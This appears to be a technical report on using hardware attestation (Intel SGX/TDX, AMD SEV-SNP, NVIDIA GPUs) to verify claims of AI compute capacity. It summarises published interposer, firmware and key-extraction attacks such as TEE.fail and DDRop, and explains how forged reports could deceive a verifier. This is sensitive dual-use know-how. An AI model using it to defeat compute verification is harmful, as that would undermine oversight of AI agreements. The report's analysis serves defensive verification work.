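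Strict rules also exclude real capacity. Suppose the company's 128 servers all have AMD processors, and 40 are still waiting for the server maker's update. If the verifier requires the update, it will accept evidence from only 88 servers, or 704 GPUs, although all 1,024 GPUs may be working. Waiving the requirement would let the verifier count them all, but it couldn't rule out forged measurements on the 40 servers without the update.

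Some fixes reduce compute capacity. Protections against Retbleed, a 2022 flaw in Intel and AMD processors, slow the affected chips, according to the Wikipedia article *Transient execution CPU vulnerability*. A verifier could forbid multithreading to avoid the stack-pointer flaw, which is exploited from the other thread on the same core, but each core would then run only one thread.

Severity scores are a poor guide to which fixes a verifier should insist on. AMD rates the stack-pointer flaw 4.6 out of 10 on the current scale. The formula lowers the score when an attacker needs administrator privileges, which is sensible for a company worried about intruders, but an operator who wants to mislead a verifier already has those privileges.

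Patching also can't protect a verifier from flaws that only an attacker knows about. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* argues that the settings of AMD's internal network span dozens of components and are too complex to test exhaustively. Disclosures so far support this. RMPocalypse, reported in October 2025, let the hypervisor write to the ownership table during start-up, which places it among the flaws that allow forged measurements (The Hacker News, 2025). AMD issued fixes, but Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior followed within 13 months. Mior worked both with and without the fix for Fabricked.

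Fabricked shows how long a verifier can be exposed. The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, server makers received the first fix on 26 November, and AMD published its bulletin on 14 April 2026. Until the fix existed, a forged report could carry the newest version number. For the next four and a half months, a verifier would have been protected only if it always required the latest firmware rather than waiting for a public warning. If the company offers attestation logs from September 2025 as evidence of the servers it ran then, no version rule can separate true measurements from forged ones.

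## What can someone with physical access to the machine do?

Someone who can open an Intel server can use less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the key that certifies its attestation reports, and then sign reports for machines that don't exist. No firmware update prevents this, so a verifier can't exclude vulnerable machines by requiring newer firmware.

A company that claims to have 1,024 H100s usually owns the servers and employs the guards, so it has physical access to the machines. It can take one apart whenever it likes, and it can afford to ruin a few while learning how to attack them. By contrast, cloud customers have some reason to consider physical attacks unlikely, because an attacker would first have to get past the provider's guards.

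The attacks published since 2025 use a memory interposer, a device placed between a processor and its memory modules to observe or alter the traffic. The attacker generally also needs control of the server's operating system or hypervisor, which the owner has. The attacks exploit two weaknesses in how server TEEs encrypt memory.

### Repeating ciphertext and stale data

Server TEEs encrypt memory with the AES cipher in a mode called XTS or the closely related XEX. As Sakurai explains, the result depends on the physical address as well as the data and the key:

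*C* = E( *K*, *a*, *P* )

Here *K* is the key, *a* is the address, *P* is the plain data and *C* is the ciphertext that travels to the memory module. The encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer without the key can therefore see when a value repeats at an address. If they know what the value was on one occasion, they can recognise it whenever it returns to that address.

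The encryption also lacks freshness, so the processor can't check whether the data it reads is current. Suppose a program writes the number 5 to an address and later replaces it with 9. If the memory module returns the earlier ciphertext, the processor decrypts it to 5 and reports no error. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare this to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates, where nobody would notice a missing new line.

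Intel's original SGX, on desktop and laptop chips, had neither weakness, because its encryption included a value that changed with every write and the processor checked that memory returned the latest version. But storing and checking this extra information takes up space and slows every access. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says Intel gave up these protections on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The other reason was speed. Encryption on a server has to keep up with hundreds of gigabytes of traffic per second, according to *Security Highlight* (2025) from Keysight, a maker of test equipment.

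### WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap in September 2025. They attacked SGX on an Intel server with DDR4, an older generation of memory, using an interposer that only recorded the encrypted traffic. The team wrote known values and noted the ciphertext each one produced, building a dictionary for looking up secret values. They used it to recover the attestation key of Intel's quoting enclave, so WireTap belongs to the most serious of the three grades of attack.

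The equipment cost about $1,000, and the extraction took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The researchers demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. They used a forged attestation report to join the test version of one, Secret Network, and received the secret seed its members share.

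Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, exploits the lack of freshness. Its interposer can make two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can copy ciphertext and put it back later. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros. Some of the same researchers carried out a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Battering RAM avoids the usual checks for duplicate addresses because its interposer behaves normally until the server has started.

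Battering RAM describes an attack that read and changed the memory of SGX enclaves on Intel chips. On AMD chips, the attack recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a malicious one was starting. AMD's security processor then signed a report that described the legitimate machine. Unlike Mior, this attack forged a measurement without control of the start-up firmware.

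Neither interposer worked with DDR5, the memory used in newer servers, including every TDX machine. SecurityWeek reported that the Battering RAM team expected a more advanced device to work on DDR5 because the underlying weakness remained. On 22 October 2025, six days before TEE.fail became public, Keysight still described DDR5 and TDX as not directly affected.

### TEE.fail

TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5. Earlier research had put the cost of a memory interposition setup at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built one for less than $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand logic analysers, which record digital signals.

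Intel requires at least eight memory modules before TDX will run, but the team's equipment could observe only one of the sixteen channels to them. The team therefore modified the operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel, and controlled the protected program closely enough to record the data at the right moment. A server's owner could do this, but an outsider with an interposer and no control of the software couldn't.

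The target was a small Intel-signed program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, on which both SGX and TDX reports depend. The enclave uses its own key, which Intel has certified, to certify the machine's attestation key. When it signs something, it looks up values in a table, and a secret number determines which ones. The team couldn't read the values, but deterministic encryption let them match each lookup to an entry in the table. From the sequence of entries used in a single signature, they worked out the secret number and then the enclave's key.

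With the certification key, the team could approve attestation keys they had generated themselves, outside any enclave. They could then use any computer to sign SGX or TDX reports with any contents. According to the Ritual engineer's post, the team produced a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, which passed verification with Intel's highest status, "UpToDate". The server that had supplied the key was fully updated, so the status wasn't an error in the usual sense.

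The same post says the attack takes about 15 minutes, while Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says it takes three. The duration matters little to an owner with unlimited time, but either estimate is short enough for a technician to carry out the attack during a routine visit.

The researchers also passed NVIDIA's GPU check without attacking a GPU. They used dstack, Phala Network's software for running applications inside TDX machines. They took a genuine attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, alongside a forged Intel report. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for using a language model, passed attestation while running without TEE protection.

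NVIDIA's signature was valid throughout, but once the team could forge the CPU's report, the verifier had no reliable evidence of which computer the GPU was in.

AMD's chips held up better only in that their attestation key stayed secret. The team tested a Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding, which works only against software. The ciphertext was still visible on the wires, and the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine, even though the code already avoided revealing secrets through its timing. These keys belonged to the tenant's software, so the result counts as a data leak. AMD's attestation secrets are not safe on every chip, though. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

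Better protection for Intel's signing enclaves wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can also steal secrets directly from other enclaves. In another test, the researchers used the interposer to take a private key from a Secret Network member's enclave. That key gave them the master key that protects the whole network, without forging a report or using Intel's attestation keys. A verifier's own test program would be exposed in the same way if it kept a long-lived secret in memory.

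The Hacker News (2025) reported no known use of TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This offers cloud customers some reassurance, but it is weaker evidence that no one has used the attack to fake capacity claims, because a company that extracted keys from its own servers would have no victim to notice.

### DDRop

DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, is the first published attack to alter the contents of DDR5 memory with an interposer. DDR5's command format blocks Battering RAM's address trick. The DDRop device instead makes a memory module discard selected writes and hides the resulting error from the processor, which later reads the old contents as current.

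The parts for each DDRop board cost $159 when the boards are built in batches of ten, excluding development and assembly. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that someone can install the board in minutes and then carry out the attack entirely in software. DDRop works with the memory running at full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow it down to suit its old instruments, which made the tampering easier to notice. The DDRop team has also published the designs and firmware, so anyone copying the attack can skip most of the research.

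To attack TDX, the team interfered with page tables, which map a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. An Intel software module manages these tables for confidential virtual machines and fills each new table with empty entries before use. If the interposer drops those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker had left in that memory, and the processor treats it as valid. This step worked every time and gave the attacker's own virtual machine access to any physical address.

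What the attacker can do next depends on which of two modes TDX is using. In the default mode, logical integrity, the attacker can damage the encrypted records of other virtual machines. The attacker doesn't have the victim's key, so the damaged record decrypts to random data. However, a single bit enables debugging, and random data turns it on half the time, so two attempts are enough on average. The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory and restore the original record, and the victim's attestation status looks the same as before.

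In the optional cryptographic integrity mode, the processor adds a check value to each block of memory, computed with the virtual machine's key. If one virtual machine overwrites another's memory, the check value no longer matches and the processor detects the change. This protects a customer whose virtual machine runs on the same computer as an attacker's.

TDX's stronger mode doesn't prevent a company from forging the measurement of its own virtual machine, because the mode only protects against writes made with a different key. TDX stores the launch measurement in a control record encrypted with that virtual machine's own key. When the virtual machine overwrites the record, the processor therefore uses the correct key and produces a correct check value for the false measurement. The virtual machine then requests a report, the Intel module copies in the false measurement, and the report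 passes verification.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones could only read its data. De Meulemeester and colleagues also interfered with protected virtual machines on AMD's platform, but report forging attestation evidence only for TDX.

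| Attack | Made public | Platforms | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | About $1,000 | Attestation key | Key extraction |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under $50 | Enclave memory on Intel, a false report on AMD | Data leak on Intel, forged measurement on AMD |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Certification key on Intel, a tenant's keys on AMD | Key extraction on Intel, data leak on AMD |
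| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | A victim's memory and a false report on TDX | Forged measurement on TDX |

The grades describe what each team demonstrated, and the method may allow more. For example, Intel (2025) acknowledges that an attacker could target SGX attestation keys with Battering RAM as well as with WireTap.

### Reports from machines that don't exist

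An attacker who forges a measurement can deceive the verifier about the software, but a genuine chip still has to sign each report, so the verifier can still conclude that a processor is there. If the verifier gets simultaneous responses from 128 different processor identifiers, then 128 processors exist, whatever software they are running.

An extracted key removes even that assurance. The company could take the key from an Intel processor, sell the processor, and use a laptop to keep answering challenges as if it still had the processor. Keysight calls this "break once, run everywhere", because a verifier can't tell from a report whether someone stole the key that signed it.

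Each Intel platform has its own certification key and certificate, so a company that wants to fake many servers needs many keys.

Suppose the company owns only 600 of the 1,024 GPUs it claims, which fill 75 servers, and wants to fake the other 53 servers. With one Intel platform per server, it needs 53 certification keys. Extracting them at 15 minutes each would take a little over 13 hours with one set of equipment. The company could buy used servers and resell them afterwards. Preparation would add to the time, but the cost would still be tiny compared with the price of 424 H100s.

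The invented servers would contain no GPUs. If the verifier requires a signed report from every GPU, the company still has to find 424 genuine ones somewhere, so the minimum GPU count holds even if someone steals the CPU keys.

That remaining count depends on the GPUs' own keys. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an extraction of an NVIDIA GPU's identity or attestation key, and the TEE.fail team borrowed a GPU report rather than forging one. A memory interposer like those used in these attacks also can't be fitted to an H100, because the GPU's memory is inside its package rather than in a slot.

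The lack of a published attack is only modest evidence that NVIDIA's GPU keys are safe. NVIDIA derives them from a secret fused into the chip. AMD also stored EPYC Milan's root secret in fuses, and a flaw in the circuit that controls access to those fuses exposed it. Kate recovered no key from the NVIDIA mining cards she unlocked, but her work shows that people outside large laboratories can tamper with NVIDIA's chips. If someone did extract GPU keys, a company could use them to fake GPUs as easily as servers, and different identifiers would no longer prove that different GPUs exist.

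### Why Intel and AMD won't fix the flaw

Neither company disputes the findings. Both learned of Battering RAM in February 2025 and replied that they don't promise their products will withstand physical attacks. Intel refers to its 2021 paper, where it had already written that this type of memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel therefore doesn't plan to list the attacks in the public CVE register of vulnerabilities. In the same statement, it thanks the security company Fortanix for reporting a possible attack with an interposer that replays data, 11 months before DDRop became public.

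Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and Xeon 6 to the list of affected products, and leaves Intel's position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

The two companies have been consistent, but Chuang and colleagues object that many customers now use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. For example, some blockchain networks admit any computer that presents a valid report. A verifier who relies on reports to check a company's own servers makes the same mistake, because the makers' guarantee holds only if the owner is trustworthy, and the report can't show that.

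Without a fix for TEE.fail, verifiers can't use the version numbers in the attestation report to detect the attack. A machine whose owner has extracted its key can show the same firmware versions and "UpToDate" status as one that nobody has opened.

### Guarded data centres

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator of BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks for the Ethereum blockchain, could steal its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users. Flashbots, the blockchain research company behind BuilderNet, says the researchers attacked a laboratory copy and argues that the attack doesn't threaten its production system. In production, operators may run machines only in approved cloud environments, and the system also checks each machine's internet address against a list, so a forged attestation report isn't enough to join.

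Physical security at the data centre is a good defence for BuilderNet. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric entry and six layers of physical access control. An interposer attack there would probably involve several people and leave traces. The post adds that these barriers are the only protection for the keys against an attacker's equipment, so one insider with 15 minutes could defeat them.

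Physical security doesn't help the verifier when a company makes a claim about its own data centre. The company's guards keep strangers away from the servers, but the verifier is worried about the company itself. Under an AI agreement, a government could keep its declared GPUs in a heavily guarded building and let its own engineers install the interposers.

According to the same post, every other TEE network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already required more than a valid attestation report to join or added such a requirement afterwards.

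### Possible remedies

Fixing the cause would require memory encryption that produces a different ciphertext for every write and lets the processor detect old data. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption engine in existing processors through a microcode update, so this would require new chips, with some loss of speed or usable memory. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for such chips, noting that Intel discontinued the desktop version of SGX partly for performance reasons.

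Software can hide repeated values by mixing random data into everything it writes. The Hacker News reported that the TEE.fail researchers expect software countermeasures to be expensive. These countermeasures would have to cover Intel's signing enclaves as well as the customer's program, and they wouldn't stop DDRop, because randomised data can still be out of date.

Cryptographic integrity mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Intel recommends it against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. It is worth requiring to protect customers' data, but it doesn't stop a company from using DDRop to forge its own measurement.

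Chuang and colleagues suggest location checks or lists of processors in secure buildings. Genuine capacity elsewhere would then no longer count. A list's reliability also depends on each processor's history, because a key that an owner extracts before the processor enters a secure building remains useful afterwards.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements could limit this problem. A factory reset gives the platform a new identifier and invalidates any endorsement of the old one. The building's operator could therefore reset each processor on arrival and endorse only the new identifier. According to the Ritual engineer's post, Intel had published the specification but not yet the tools to use it, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

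In the longer term, new hardware could protect its keys from the owner. The Trustless TEE Initiative, which Flashbots launched, supports research on chips that regenerate a key when needed from tiny physical variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. The signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and the planned full TEE still needs a feasibility study. Neither would change the servers that companies already own.

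For existing servers, inspectors could look for interposers or seal the machines. Forging a measurement with DDRop requires the interposer to be in place during the attack, so a seal or a surprise visit might reveal it. Key extraction leaves less evidence, because the company can remove the equipment as soon as it has the key, and an inspector who opens the server later will see ordinary memory modules. Inspectors would therefore have to seal the machines before the company first had unsupervised access to the processors, or supervise a reset and seal the machines immediately afterwards.

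## Whom must the verifier trust, and what happens when that trust fails?

A verifier who accepts an attestation report relies on several parties besides the machine's operator, and usually can't check their work. One company often fills most of these roles. For an NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA designs the chip, certifies its identity, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values, runs a verification service and answers queries about revoked certificates. Any of these parties could mislead the verifier because it is dishonest, an intruder has taken over its systems, or a government has ordered it to.

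| Party | What the verifier relies on it for | What it could make the verifier believe |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Hardware that records and signs the truth | That a chip is running approved software when it isn't |
| Factory or service that installs and certifies keys | One secret identity for each genuine chip | That GPUs exist which nobody ever made |
| Firmware signer | Firmware that fills in the report correctly | That a slower GPU is a faster model |
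| Publisher of reference values | The hashes of acceptable software | That altered firmware is approved, or that working GPUs have failed |
| Online verification service | A correct verdict on the evidence | That all 1,024 GPUs passed when none responded |
| Publisher of revocations | Prompt notice of stolen keys | That a stolen key is still good, or that an honest chip's key is stolen |

A verifier can run the checks on its own computer instead of relying on the online service, but it still needs the maker's root certificate, reference values and revocations. A second company's service may not check all the evidence independently. When a customer asks Intel to check a TDX machine and its NVIDIA GPU together, Intel checks the CPU's report itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and includes NVIDIA's verdict in the result.

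Reference values are a weak point for software that NVIDIA, Intel and AMD don't make. The security blog Unmitigated Risk reports that few firmware and operating-system vendors publish signed measurements, and cites a 2025 survey in which 84 per cent of respondents named checking attestation as their top challenge. If the verifier instead copies the expected hash from one of the company's own servers, a match shows only that another server runs the same software as that one.

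The makers may also know their chips' secrets. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes an online service that creates a chip's certificate on request, even for firmware versions that AMD hasn't released. Since each combination of versions has its own key, AMD probably keeps the secret each chip derives its keys from. If so, an intruder who copied AMD's records could sign reports for any chip in them.

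### What one leaked key is worth

Suppose the company that claims to have 1,024 H100s has no GPUs but has bought one stolen H100 attestation key. Nobody has publicly reported stealing such a key, although researchers have used a memory interposer to extract the equivalent key from Intel processors.

If the verifier checks only signatures and certificates, the company can use a laptop to sign 1,024 reports, each with a fresh nonce. The verifier would credit it with a peak speed of 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If the verifier also compares device identities, all 1,024 reports contain the same identifier and count as one GPU. A company with 600 real GPUs would need 424 stolen keys, each from a different GPU that it doesn't have, to reach 1,024. In general:

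real GPUs ≥ distinct identifiers − leaked keys

If the verifier were sure that no more than 20 keys had leaked, 1,024 identifiers would still prove that at least 1,004 GPUs existed. In practice, the verifier can only estimate how many keys have leaked, because someone who steals a key has no reason to disclose the theft.

The formula fails if a key isn't tied to one chip. According to the confidential-computing company enclaive, AMD's alternative keys for cloud providers come from seeds that AMD's service keeps for each provider. Someone with one leaked key could therefore fake any number of that provider's processors.

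It also fails if someone obtains a key that the maker uses to sign chip certificates. They can then invent any number of identities, each with its own key and a valid certificate, so the proven minimum falls to zero.

AMD's design allows a partial defence against a stolen signing key. Its certificate service returns an error for a chip that doesn't exist, so a verifier who requests every certificate directly from AMD, rather than accepting copies from the prover, would notice invented chip identifiers. The defence fails if the thief also controls the service or if AMD is dishonest. The verifier would then need other evidence, such as factory output and sales records.

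### The AMD microcode flaw

An honest maker with a well-guarded signing key can still lose control over its firmware. AMD, for example, signs every update to its processors' microcode, which translates a program's instructions into hardware operations. The processors are supposed to reject any update without a valid signature, but in 2024 Google researchers found a way to make them accept updates that AMD had never signed (CVE-2024-56161).

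*Re: AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces Google's advisory about a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode updates. Before verifying a signature, the processor condensed the update with a function that wasn't designed as a secure hash. Anyone who knew the function's key could make a different update produce the same result. Every processor needed this key to perform the check, and AMD had used the same one from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4. In a second post, Solar Designer quotes the researchers' conclusion that revealing the key from a single processor compromised all the others that shared it.

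Exploiting the flaw requires administrator control of the host, which an operator already has. Google demonstrated it with an update that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. The update also marked the number as invalid, so correctly written software would ignore it. An update without that mark could presumably make the keys generated inside a confidential virtual machine predictable, including the key for its connection to a verifier.

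The flaw could therefore undermine a capacity claim even if the measurement was correct. The chip would correctly report that it had loaded the verifier's approved program for counting GPUs, but the altered processor might not execute the program as written. AMD describes the effect as a loss of confidentiality and integrity for the virtual machine and doesn't mention stolen attestation keys, so a count of processor identifiers would probably have remained reliable.

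Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024. AMD gave server makers a fix in December, and the two companies published their advisories on 3 February 2025, 131 days after the report. By then, a motherboard maker had mentioned the fix in its public release notes. In April, AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected products but was still preparing the fix for its Zen 5 servers.

The fix replaces the unsuitable function and, on some platforms, updates the firmware that attestation reports describe. A verifier can therefore require SEV-SNP firmware version 24 or higher on the EPYC 7003 series and 23 or higher on the 9004 series. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that an operating-system update alone can't fully resolve the flaw, because the processor checks microcode before the operating system starts. The owner has to install new start-up firmware from the server maker.

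### Why machines with known flaws stay trusted

Intel restores trust after a flaw through a process called Trusted Computing Base recovery. It first releases corrected firmware, then issues new certificates and new reference data that list the versions it considers current. A machine with the fix can prove that it has the new version, and verifiers that use the new data will classify an unpatched machine as out of date.

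Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues found in *SoK*, better known as SGX.Fail, that this process let machines with publicly known flaws keep Intel's TRUSTED status for months. On 9 August 2022, other researchers disclosed flaws that let attackers read secrets from SGX enclaves. Two months later, affected machines still had TRUSTED status. Van Schaik's team used one to join Secret Network, the blockchain that WireTap later attacked, and extracted the master secret that all members share.

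According to the study's website, *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, Intel had known about one of the flaws since December 2021 but had planned the recovery for March 2023. After hearing from the researchers, Intel brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines and January 2023 for popular servers and desktops. Attack code that could expose attestation keys was public throughout this period.

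Secret Network's developers estimated that 4 per cent of the members that had joined before they froze registration were potentially vulnerable. The estimate comes from registration records, so it leaves out anyone who prepared the attack without registering the vulnerable machine.

Part of the delay comes from the number of companies involved. The chip maker sends the fix to server and motherboard makers, who test it on each product, and the owner then has to install it. Van Schaik and colleagues examined start-up firmware from six manufacturers for fixes to six SGX flaws. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after public disclosure to cover half of its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. The researchers assumed that every product eventually gets the fix, so the real delays may be longer. For comparison, they cite earlier research in which 78.8 per cent of software vulnerabilities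 already had a fix when they became public.

Intel also delays enforcement deliberately. It explains that services that rely on attestation could lose a large share of their users if it declared every unpatched machine out of date on the day of disclosure. Some companies don't enforce the new versions even after the deadline. The makers of PowerDVD, a program that plays Blu-ray films, accepted outdated machines because few customers would update their start-up firmware to watch a film. SGX.Fail extracted an attestation key from one such machine and used it to obtain the keys that protect the discs.

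Verifiers can now choose whether to accept this delay. Intel offers "early" reference data on the day of disclosure and "standard" data 12 months later. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, posted by Scott_R_Intel on the company's forum, explains that a verifier gets the standard data unless it requests the early data. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, the TDX fixes disclosed on 10 February 2026 become part of the standard data on 10 February 2027. In December 2026, a verifier using the default will therefore still accept a TDX machine without those fixes as up to date.

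The security company Fortanix warned Intel in September 2024 that an operator could postpone updates for the whole grace period without the customer noticing. Intel responded by publishing numbers that let verifiers tell newer reference data from older, so someone checking a capacity claim can now insist on the newest data.

### Revoking a stolen key

Revocation applies to individual keys rather than old versions. Intel and AMD publish signed lists of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept, while NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes an online service that reports the current status of a GPU's certificate. Both methods depend on the maker learning that someone has stolen a key.

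TEE.fail released a bot that produced fake attestation reports signed with a genuine Intel key. Intel revoked the key's certificate and told verifiers to download a revocation list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after the attack became public. Verifiers with an older copy would still accept the fakes. The checking tool that came with the bot used such a copy, so the bot's reports still passed. TEE.fail had made the key's theft public, but a company that extracted a key from its own server to support a false capacity claim would keep quiet, and Intel might never revoke the key.

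Revoking a single chip may be harder on AMD's platform. Standard revocation lists identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number, but AMD's specification gives every chip certificate the serial number zero and doesn't explain how the list could single out one chip. AMD could stop issuing certificates for a compromised chip, but those it had already issued last seven years. A verifier can protect itself by keeping its own list of banned chip identifiers.

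Even prompt revocation leaves old evidence in doubt. The date on a revocation list shows when the maker revoked the certificate, not when the thief obtained the key. If the company offers a year of daily reports as proof that a GPU was available, and the maker later revokes that GPU's certificate, the verifier can't tell which reports are genuine.

### Makers in a rival country

Under an agreement between rival governments, the verifier may distrust the chip's maker as well as its owner. Gloria Z argues that relying only on makers based in the country under inspection would probably be unacceptable, since a government with its national security at stake might persuade them to collude or hide a backdoor.

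Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. Chinese inspectors checking a declared cluster of H100s in the United States would depend on NVIDIA's certificates, firmware signatures and revocations. They might also need its permission, because NVIDIA announced that its attestation services would require an access key from August 2025. NVIDIA says it collects users' internet addresses and the unique identity of each GPU, so it could learn which GPUs the inspectors had checked. American inspectors would have the same problem with a Chinese cluster built from Chinese chips.

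If the agreement limited compute, the government under inspection would want to hide real GPUs, not invent imaginary ones. It could order the manufacturer to give inspectors production records that omit some GPUs. It could also demand copies of the attestation keys for its declared GPUs, move those GPUs to a secret site, and use the copies to keep answering challenges. Unlike a relay attack, this would require no connection to the hidden GPUs.

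Inspecting the finished chips would not easily reveal such a scheme. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and checking its circuits means taking the chip apart and comparing them with a design that NVIDIA keeps secret. Even a perfect inspection would not show whether anyone had copied the key before the chip left the factory.

Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem in using TEEs to verify AI agreements. She expects that engineers can find and fix the software flaws and side channels with enough effort. But outsiders can't see how chipmakers design and manufacture their chips, so attestation only moves trust from the operator to the chipmaker. Letting an auditor into the factory moves it again, to the auditor. In her view, the hardest part to accept is that the chipmakers generate or certify the keys.

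The argument is convincing for evidence about identity, such as whether 1,024 certificates represent 1,024 GPUs. But it covers only part of a capacity claim, and Gloria Z herself lists accounting for all the compute in a data centre among the problems without a settled solution.

### Open designs, samples and several roots

One response is to publish the design of the hardware root of trust, the small block that stores a chip's keys and other secrets and measures its firmware, so that anyone can search it for flaws or backdoors. OpenTitan and Caliptra are two such designs, and Gloria Z notes that some Chromebooks already use an open design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to use OpenTitan or Caliptra in a sealed processor that would monitor an AI chip.

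Outside review does find problems. Google examined Intel's TDX 1.5 software module and found a flaw that could leak the module's confidential memory, along with several other weaknesses. But a published design covers only a small part of a GPU, and inspectors would still need evidence that the factory built what the design describes.

An open design also doesn't show who knows the keys. A chip that generates its key from physical variations in its silicon would help, because the maker would never need to see the key. But someone would still have to certify that the key belonged to an H100 and not to a program on a laptop.

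Another option is for inspectors to take GPUs at random and examine them destructively. If a fraction *f* of the GPUs are altered and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of missing every altered one is approximately:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

Inspectors who sampled 30 of 1,024 GPUs would have about a 4 per cent chance of missing the fraud if a tenth of the GPUs were altered, but about a 74 per cent chance if only a hundredth were. A backdoor in the design would be in every GPU, so inspectors could find it in the first one they examined, provided they recognised it, but sampling can't detect copied keys.

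Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections do at nuclear sites. Inspecting a random sample of GPUs suits that aim because the owner doesn't know in advance which ones inspectors will choose.

Verifiers could also require signatures from several independent roots. For example, two governments could each install a key in a GPU's security block, and the verifier would accept only reports signed with both. Forging a report would then require compromising both keys. If each key had an independent 5 per cent chance of compromise, the chance that both were compromised would be 0.25 per cent. A verifier that accepted either signature would be worse off than with a single key, because the chance that at least one was compromised would be 9.75 per cent.

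Today's combined CPU and GPU reports don't provide this protection. They contain signatures from two companies, but each company certifies only its own chip, so the verifier still has to trust NVIDIA alone for the GPU count. Both companies are also subject to the same government, so a single legal order could compromise both roots.

None of these measures protects a key forever. Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted a root SGX key from Gemini Lake, a low-power consumer processor. That key protects other keys stored in the chip's fuses, which no update can change. Nobody has demonstrated the attack on current server processors. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* assesses a claim by Ermolov about the same kind of fuse keys. The company found no practical damage and considers the impact minimal because the affected chips have reached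 the end of their life. But an agreement could depend on the same GPUs for many years, which would give attackers time to develop similar methods for them.

### Signature algorithms and quantum computers

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA all use signature algorithms that a large quantum computer could break. AMD uses RSA with 4,096-bit keys for its root and processor-family certificates, and the elliptic-curve algorithm ECDSA on the P-384 curve for the keys that sign reports. NVIDIA's GPUs also use ECDSA on P-384, and Intel's SGX and TDX use it on the smaller P-256 curve.

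These algorithms are secure only as long as nobody can calculate a private key from its public key. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do this with Shor's algorithm. An attacker could then calculate AMD's private root key from its public certificate and create unlimited identities without breaking into AMD or touching a chip. The attacker could also forge backdated reports, so archived evidence would lose its value. AMD's root certificates are valid for 25 years, which leaves a long time for someone to build such a computer.

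Replacements exist, but their signatures are larger. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, compare the main candidates:

| Algorithm | Signature size in bytes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-384, for comparison | 96 | A quantum computer could break it |
| ML-DSA | 2,420 to 4,627 | Needs protection against side channels |
| FN-DSA | 666 to 1,280 | Needs floating-point hardware |
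| SLH-DSA | 7,856 to 49,856 | Slow to sign |
| LMS and XMSS | 2,500 to 12,000 | The signer must never reuse part of a key |

D'Onghia and Lioy prefer the last three algorithms, which depend only on well-studied hash functions, for signing start-up firmware. The maker signs this firmware, so speed matters less and the maker can track which parts of a key it has used. The machine itself must sign attestation reports quickly, and the paper cites a comparison in which FN-DSA was the most efficient choice. Measurements can stay as they are if they use a strong enough hash function, such as the SHA-384 that AMD uses.

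Chip makers have made limited progress on post-quantum signatures for attestation reports. AMD's January 2025 specification lists only RSA and ECDSA. An Intel sales document (2026) lists post-quantum cryptography as a feature of its business PC platform, but doesn't establish that Intel's servers use it to sign attestation reports. Existing GPUs may never switch, because NVIDIA fuses the identity key into each chip at the factory. A verifier might therefore have to choose between accepting the old signatures and excluding all H100s.

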